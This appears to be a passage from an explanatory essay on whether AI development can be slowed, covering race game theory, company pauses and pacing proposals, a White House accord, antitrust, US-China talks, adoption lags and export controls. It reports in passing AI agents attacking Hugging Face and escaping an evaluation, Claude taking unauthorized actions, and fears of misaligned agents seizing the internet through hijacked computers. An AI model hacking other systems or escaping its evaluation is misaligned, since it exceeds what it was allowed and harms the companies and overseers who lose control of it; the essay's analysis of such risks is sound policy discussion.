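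A permanent ban is harder to maintain than a temporary halt because each new government has to decide whether to keep it, often after the technology has become cheaper. A temporary halt can also win over people who want the technology. Berg explains that the biologists at Asilomar accepted inconvenient rules because they had a stake in their science advancing. AI developers might accept a pause for the same reason if it had clear conditions for ending, but they would give up far more money than the biologists did, and probably for much longer than the biologists' seven months.

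## Can rival companies and governments agree to slow down?

An AI company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a rival, and a government may fear military defeat. Both decide whether to slow down based partly on what they expect their rivals to do.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. They could be companies or countries. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

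| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking them. The two sides need penalties for racing, or inspections that expose a racer before it has gained much.

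Now suppose that a developer who races alone might lose control of the result, so that racing alone pays only 2:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by doing whatever B does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Which one results depends on trust. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, restraint yields 3p on average and racing yields 1 + p, so restraint is better for A if p is above one half.

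The two tables differ only in how dangerous racing alone is, and nobody can measure that. Suppose that racing alone is worth 4 if the winner keeps control and −6 if it doesn't. If A puts the chance of losing control at q, racing alone is worth 4 − 10q, and A needs a p above 1 ÷ 10q before restraint makes sense:

| Chance of losing control | Payoff from racing alone | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
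| 0 | 4 | racing is always better |
| 5% | 3.5 | racing is always better |
| 20% | 2 | above 50% |
| 30% | 1 | above 33% |
| 40% | 0 | above 25% |

The −6 is invented, so the exact percentages mean little. But two people who agree on every other fact can face different incentives because they disagree about the danger, and one sceptic is enough to start a race. If B puts the risk at 5%, B will race whatever A does. Even if A puts it at 40%, A will race too if A knows what B thinks.

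In reality, a loss of control would also hurt the side that held back, and it could happen when both sides race. If the model includes the same risk in those outcomes, the trust needed at a 20% risk falls from 50% to about 44%. Restraint is still not a good response to a rival that races, because in this model holding back alone would not prevent the disaster. So someone can believe that the race may end in catastrophe and still keep racing.

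### From an option to a plan

In June 2026 Anthropic said it wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported this alongside OpenAI's position, published a day earlier, that democratic governments had to set the rules and companies could not do so alone.

In July employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had more than 1,200 signatures when Nolan (2026) reported its release in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and later had 1,386. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to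 slow down.

According to the statement, nobody slows down alone because every company and country is under competitive pressure, which matches the first table. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, signed because he hoped the statement would create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, which fits the second table. If every developer privately puts the danger at 20% but assumes that its rivals put it at 5%, they will all race. A public list of signatories can correct that assumption without changing any developer's own estimate of the danger.

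In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to slow down immediately. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

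He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and he believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's argument for pausing late. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
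2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

A company acting alone can take only the first step, and Anthropic committed to it. Evaluators do not change the payoffs much, but they can provide the trust needed in the situation shown in the second table.

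Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Their replies are also weak evidence about which game they are playing, because a developer in either game would want everyone to slow down, though in the first game it could then race ahead.

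### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The pacing element would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

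Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks careful developers can build it safely. He also defends Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy also draws rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei partly agrees, acknowledging that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

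### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published two principles of their own, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The first is that developers should limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may be, and raise that limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

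The limit in Altman and Brockman's first principle would still apply after researchers had solved alignment. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could not understand it. The MIRI treaty would let a halt end once researchers knew how to align superintelligence.

The difficulty is measuring how smart a model is. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes three weaknesses. Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, they miss the gains from letting a model reason step by step, and outsiders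 cannot check OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes the first two.

Perplexity also lacks a useful human baseline for judging whether a model is smarter than people. In a 2022 experiment, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next piece of text than even fairly small language models. A regulator could use perplexity to compare models with each other, but would need other tests to compare a model with a person.

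OpenAI has not settled who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. It says the standards must be shared because otherwise the more careful companies would be at a disadvantage. This explanation fairly describes the problem in the first table but does not solve it.

### What the companies have done

Both companies have also stopped some work. Altman said in July that the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost". Brockman said the company had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

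*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and assigned its pretraining researchers to safeguards. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

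These pauses have drawbacks for the companies, but even a company in the first game would have reason to make them. If its agents break into other firms' computers, it risks lawsuits and lost customers, so a few weeks of repairs may be in its interest whatever its rivals do.

Anthropic's latest delay is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company has postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if safety work has not progressed enough by then. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have already moved from capabilities to safety and security, that more than 100 other employees will follow, and that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal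 security flaws.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But in September he wanted an extra year or two for alignment, which is longer than the American lead over China and several times the usual gap between American companies. A company that delayed that long by itself would fall behind, and if all the American companies did so together, they could lose their lead over China. His first step might make a slowdown easier to check, but getting the extra time he wants depends on the other two steps.

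### The White House accord

President Trump has refused to impose a slowdown. He prefers light regulation, and before his September summit with Xi Jinping he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord instead. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company is to have:

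- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board that receives their reports

The accord sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. It also does not address pace, so a company could follow all four points and still double its speed every year. The accord would give rivals little reason to trust one another, because the auditors report to the company's own board.

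Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that he planned to name about ten people to oversee it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already had such controls and that the accord is weaker than what the companies had publicly demanded that month. However, the signatories accepted that lawmakers might later turn the four steps into law, so the accord could become the basis for binding rules.

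Some binding rules exist. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, can compel testimony. On 30 September it disclosed an investigation into how AI companies contain their agents and report incidents. Neither the law nor the investigation limits how fast a company may make its models more capable.

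### Would an agreement be legal?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production, because cartels do this to raise prices. A court might see a joint pause in much the same way. Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had suggested.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now also known as SpaceXAI). They claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Expressing similar opinions does not prove an agreement, and each company can still slow down on its own. But the suit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to discourage the detailed talks that a real agreement would need.

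The law therefore lets a company slow down alone while its rival races, the worst outcome in either table, but makes it risky for two companies to agree that both will slow down, the best outcome. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the same limit for everyone would largely avoid the problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

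### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed at their summit to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The name can mislead because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including today's chatbots. Trump and Xi planned the next exchange for November.

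Chinese state media confirmed the AI hotline between China and the United States, according to UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026). The hotline could stop either government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. It does not limit what either side builds, just as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow did not limit missiles. In the same week, other world leaders proposed international control over AI, but neither the United States nor China joined them.

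Trump claimed that China also wanted to leave AI where it was, but Xi's words were more cautious. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes him as saying that both countries had the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

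If Chinese leaders believe what the essay argues, they may be playing the second game, in which an agreement could hold. They also have a simpler reason to encourage a slowdown, since the country that is behind gains most when the country ahead stops. American officials could suspect that motive, and Chinese officials have grounds for suspicion too. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chinese officials could see this as a plan to keep America ahead during the slowdown.

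### Safety, profit and the case for speed

Some American officials think the companies' warnings are a commercial tactic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules to protect it from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has made a similar charge. AI Central argues that the four steps in the accord suit companies that already have large safety teams and would burden smaller ones if made law.

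Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. The company's fears can be genuine even if the rules it wants would help it, so the burden each proposal would place on it is a more useful test than sincerity. The accord places almost no burden on the large companies. Amodei's law would let a regulator block Anthropic's own models, which makes self-interest a less likely motive, although a limit on speed would also help whichever company was ahead to stay there. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, eleven days after it went public. That suggests investors were not very worried about the delay, but a single day's price is weak evidence of why Amodei chose it.

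Jensen Huang, who signed the accord for Nvidia, has argued for speed. Early in 2026 he told the *No Priors* podcast that constant talk of doom was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer as well as more useful. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slower race, but Huang's argument has some support, since companies do find and fix many faults by building and deploying better models. The argument fails if a fault can cause a disaster before anyone fixes it. If Huang is right, neither payoff table applies, because racing would leave both sides better off than mutual restraint, and they would have no reason to negotiate a slowdown.

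### How much has slowed?

So far the slowdown consists of some training runs that started or finished weeks late. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, over a period that included the company's summer pause. If Anthropic made no progress during the new six-week delay and then returned to that speed, it would still average about 1.8 times the old rate over a year.

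The real loss will be smaller because, as Amodei acknowledges, Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. Much of the feedback loop depends on such research, so postponing pretraining may barely slow the loop. Outsiders would need audited figures on compute use to know whether Anthropic is now using the chips freed by the delay to make AI safer or more capable.

OpenAI and Anthropic both continued to release advanced models after calling for a slowdown, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. A six-week delay at one company is too short to change a forecast of SAR sometime in 2027.

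The companies have made more progress on building trust than on agreeing to slow down. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Altman has promised them similar access to OpenAI. If every leading company had evaluators who could tell the others whether it was keeping to a common limit, restraint would be much safer for companies in the second game. But the companies have not yet agreed on a limit.

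## Can the spread of advanced AI be slowed once it exists?

Even if nobody agrees to limit development, people can adopt what developers build slowly, and governments can try to keep chips and methods from other developers. The use of AI and the ability to build it can spread separately. For example, a billion people can use a model that only one company knows how to make, and a small laboratory can copy a model that hardly anyone uses.

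### From invention to everyday use

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if models improve quickly. They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion, in their narrow sense, is the change in working practices, organisations and laws that lets people get the full benefit.

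Each stage has its own speed limit. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, quotes its example of software for predicting sepsis. The software seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Developers learn about such faults only when people use the product, so slow adoption can also delay the next round of invention.

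Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so society has many chances to shape the results and can worry less about how fast the models improve. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against this, because the agent broke out of an evaluation before any customer was involved. The claim holds only if "deployment" includes a company's own tests, and society has little say over those.

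The guide also described the AI community as "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take that possibility more seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects.

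Kapoor and colleagues criticise two groups. One, which includes many AI chief executives and some of the industry's harshest critics, assumes that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants AI to fit around them. In medicine, the first group expects AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials take years but ask whether they could be faster. Past delays are an uncertain guide to future ones if people can shorten them.

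### Why electric motors took forty years

The electric motor is the standard example of a technology that spread slowly. Factories first used motors to drive machinery in about 1884 (Devine, 1983). Motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 (David, 1990, *The Dynamo and the Computer*), just over 50% in 1919, and nearly 80% in 1929 (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*).

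Productivity growth sped up later still. American manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about thirty years, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. At first, owners who bought electric motors used them to turn sections of the old shafts, an arrangement called group drive. This saved some energy but left the building and the work much as before. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could have one storey and lighter walls. Managers could put machines in the order of the work, so materials moved straight through, and could rearrange one department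 without stopping the others.

To get these gains, an owner usually had to build a new factory, and it made no sense to scrap an old one that still earned money. David and Wright also point to changes outside the factory, without which the motor would not have produced the surge. Power from large central stations became much cheaper after 1914, once utilities had largely escaped regulation by individual towns. Mass immigration from Europe ended, which raised wages and gave employers a reason to use labour better. The 1920s were also a good time to borrow and build.

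Steam power was also slow to bring gains. According to IMF (2025), the historian Nicholas Crafts found that Britain saw them only after 1830, partly because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy.

AI may not take as long as electricity did, because a firm can change its software without rebuilding its premises and can use AI to help plan its reorganisation. But the number of AI users is a poor measure of AI's effect on output, just as the number of electric motors would have been for electricity. Half of factory power was already electric in 1919, just before productivity began to rise quickly.

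### More's surge

The philosopher Max More applied similar reasoning to superintelligence in 1998, in the collection *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity." He doubted that everything would change within weeks of the AI's arrival, because a very fast mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money, and work with slower people and companies.

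The argument that AI's spread would be slowed depends on how many AIs there are. Max More thought that a few superintelligences would hardly speed up the economy, while millions of fast minds working together would bring impressively fast improvements, though still no sudden break. Today a company with one automated researcher could run as many copies as its chips allowed, so the scenario with millions is the relevant one. The constraints on AI's spread would also fail if an AI stopped needing people's cooperation, for example because it controlled its own factories.

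In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), More placed the surge around the middle of the century and probably no later than 2100. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved in the mid-1990s, and More complained that forecasts rarely allowed for such delays. Kurzweil compared ethical and legal obstacles to stones in a river, which the water flows around. He pointed out that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely disturbed the growth of computing.

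Kurzweil's evidence is mostly about how much computing a dollar buys, and More's is about what businesses did with that computing. Computers became cheaper every year, but many offices gained little from them. More expected a surge to transform human life within a historically short period, so it could also be very disruptive.

### How quickly are people taking up AI?

By some measures, AI has spread faster than any earlier technology. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (IT之家, 2026) gives more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying customers for ChatGPT. The Polish news report *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (TVN24) gives a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini, but monthly counts include occasional users and cannot be compared directly with weekly ones. Anthropic (2025) reports that the share of US employees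 who used AI at work rose from 20% to 40% in two years. The internet took about five years to reach a similar level.

ChatGPT's growth has slowed. Its weekly users doubled to 800 million in the eight months to October 2025, then grew by half over about the next year. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had first planned.

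Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures measure access and occasional use. They cite a finding that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after those models came out. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. These figures are now one to two years old and probably understate current use, but they show that a technology can have many users who each use it only a little.

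Personal agents, which act on a user's behalf, are a newer test. On 21 October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). That is quick, but it is less than 3% of the two countries' population, and some of those people may have barely used the agent. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September for customers on its more expensive plans. It opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026).

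Agents could shorten the lag. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the user's existing accounts, so nobody has to redesign those services first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a more general form of this argument, in which a sufficiently capable system could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve its own deployment problems. The same review notes that the lack of a visible effect on the whole economy is consistent either with firms integrating AI slowly or with firms making changes that will bring benefits later, as electrification did.

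### Natural lags and chosen ones

Some delays are physical, such as the time a disease takes to respond to a drug or the time it takes to build a factory. People choose to impose other delays and can remove them just as quickly.

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (September 2026). A district can keep such a rule for years, but it has little control over what students do on their phones at home. The rules may delay changes in how schools teach, but they do almost nothing to delay the development of more capable models.

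California's restriction on Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, combines both kinds of lag. On 11 November, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026).

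The day before the ban, Kapoor and colleagues had cited resistance to self-driving cars as an example of defending the status quo at the public's expense. If Waymo's figure is right, keeping its cars off the road for long could lead to more deaths. But the figure is an average over millions of ordinary miles, so it doesn't show how the cars behave at a closed road, and state officials had just seen them behave badly at one. Engineers need time to fix the fault, and the state decides how much proof of the repair to demand.

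AI or its developers can shorten some of these lags but not others:

| Cause of delay | Natural or chosen? | Can better AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Users have to learn which tool to use | Mostly natural | Yes. GPT-5 chose when to "think", and use of thinking models rose sharply |
| Firms have to reorganise their work | Partly both | Somewhat, if agents can work with existing systems |
| Clinical trials | Partly both | Somewhat, if regulators accept simulated tests for some purposes |
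| School bans | Chosen | Only by changing officials' minds |
| Old equipment in air traffic control | Neither quite fits | Not by itself |

The guide's example is air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century even though the drawbacks of failing to modernise are obvious. Nobody decided to keep the old technology, but no single organisation can easily replace it. Lags like this could last a long time even if AI offered a perfect replacement.

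These obstacles to adoption can hold back careful users more than careless ones. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own staff before using a model, but a criminal who wants to use one for fraud needs nobody's approval.

### How far behind are open models?

The second kind of spread is from one developer to another. It happens fastest when a company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model, train it further or remove its safeguards. The company cannot recall published weights, though it can cut off customers who use its model through a website.

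The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and trail the leading American models by some months. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which puts a rough upper limit on this gap. If the gap persists and Chinese companies keep publishing their models' weights, an American company that withholds a model's weights delays the public release of a similar model by less than a year. The gap between open models and the best models in existence is larger, because leading companies use some models internally before releasing them.

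A laboratory with few chips has to wait longer. Suppose it has 1% of the compute that a leading company used to train a model, and never buys more. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the laboratory could match the model after about four years. If the compute needed to catch up falls 60-fold a year, as MIRI estimates, it would take about 13 months. Either way, withholding weights gives people time to prepare defences, such as repairing software before many people have a model that can attack it, but it does not keep the capability rare for decades.

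### What export controls can delay

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. How much this delays Chinese developers depends on whether the controls reduce the number of chips they have or slow the growth of that number. Suppose again that compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, and that Chinese developers have equally good algorithms:

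| Chinese developer's compute | Lag behind the American leader |
|---|---|
| 10% of the leader's, growing equally fast | 14 months |
| 15% of the leader's, growing equally fast | 11 months |
| Equal at first, but with no new chips | Grows by about five and a half months each year |

In the first two rows, the lag is constant. A control that leaves a country with a tenth of its rival's compute therefore causes a one-time delay of a little over a year, whereas under a complete stop to new chips the lag keeps growing. A complete stop is unlikely because China makes its own chips. The real lag could be longer than in the table if fewer chips meant fewer experiments and worse algorithms, or shorter if Chinese developers copied American methods.

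Smuggling reduces the delay. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official told the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Nobody has published a reliable count of the smuggled chips. The first two rows show that moderate smuggling, enough to raise a country's compute by half, would cut its lag by between two and three months, which would weaken the controls but not make them useless.

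China has begun to write its own export controls. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed restricting 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

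As written, the draft would delay foreign developers very little. They could keep every Chinese model they have already downloaded, and the most capable systems are American. The draft matters mainly because it would let the Chinese government stop future releases. If officials refused licences for the best open-weight models, developers elsewhere would have to rely on weaker ones, and the gap between open models and the leading ones could widen from months to a year or more. Nothing in the draft suggests that officials plan to do this, and the ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

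Controls on the spread of advanced AI also let the leading country pause development for longer without losing its lead, but they give its rival another reason to distrust an offer to negotiate.

### Does slow adoption slow AI research?

None of these measures directly slows a company that uses its own models for research, because it needs no licence, sales contract or change in school policy to do so. Its staff are expert users who can rebuild their own tools. Anthropic, for example, already uses Claude for part of its research. A model might help to design its successor within months, even if a hospital took ten years to make full use of that same model.

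Slow adoption could still hurt AI research by reducing its funding. Businesses supplied 40% of OpenAI's revenue by the summer, according to PYMNTS, and OpenAI forecast that it would burn $25 billion in cash this year. Investors cover the shortfall because they expect many more customers. If businesses took much longer than expected to find good uses for AI, investors might pay for fewer chips.

If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a fall in the annual growth of compute from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold would delay a milestone 3.4 years away by 1.2 years and a milestone one year away by about four months. The four-month estimate is probably too high, because companies have already ordered many of next year's chips. Weak demand could therefore considerably delay a milestone in the 2030s, but would barely affect SAR in 2027.

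Narayanan and Kapoor reply that research has slow steps of its own. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human chess player within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which needed two decades of trials on real roads. Much useful knowledge is similarly hard to acquire. Companies keep some of it secret, staff know some of it but have never written it down, and people can gain some only by experimenting on patients or whole economies. The guide concludes that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the machine.

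AI research falls between chess and driving. Researchers can run most experiments on computers their employer owns, without waiting for the public. But the experiments use scarce chips, and large training runs take months. With a fixed delay like that, the standard model no longer produces a singularity, though growth can still be very fast. Judging which results matter is also harder than seeing who won a chess game. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones.

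These are good reasons to doubt the earliest forecasts, but they are little help to anyone who wants to delay AI by slowing its adoption. Banning chatbots in schools, for example, doesn't make a training run take longer. User feedback is the one clear way that adoption affects AI development, and for AI research the most useful feedback comes from the company's own programmers and researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

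Slow adoption affects research more when that research has to happen outside the lab. A robot maker needs trials in real homes, and a drug company needs patients. In those fields, rules that restrict use also limit what developers can learn. Waymo, for example, cannot gain experience with driverless freeway trips while its cars have to stay off freeways.
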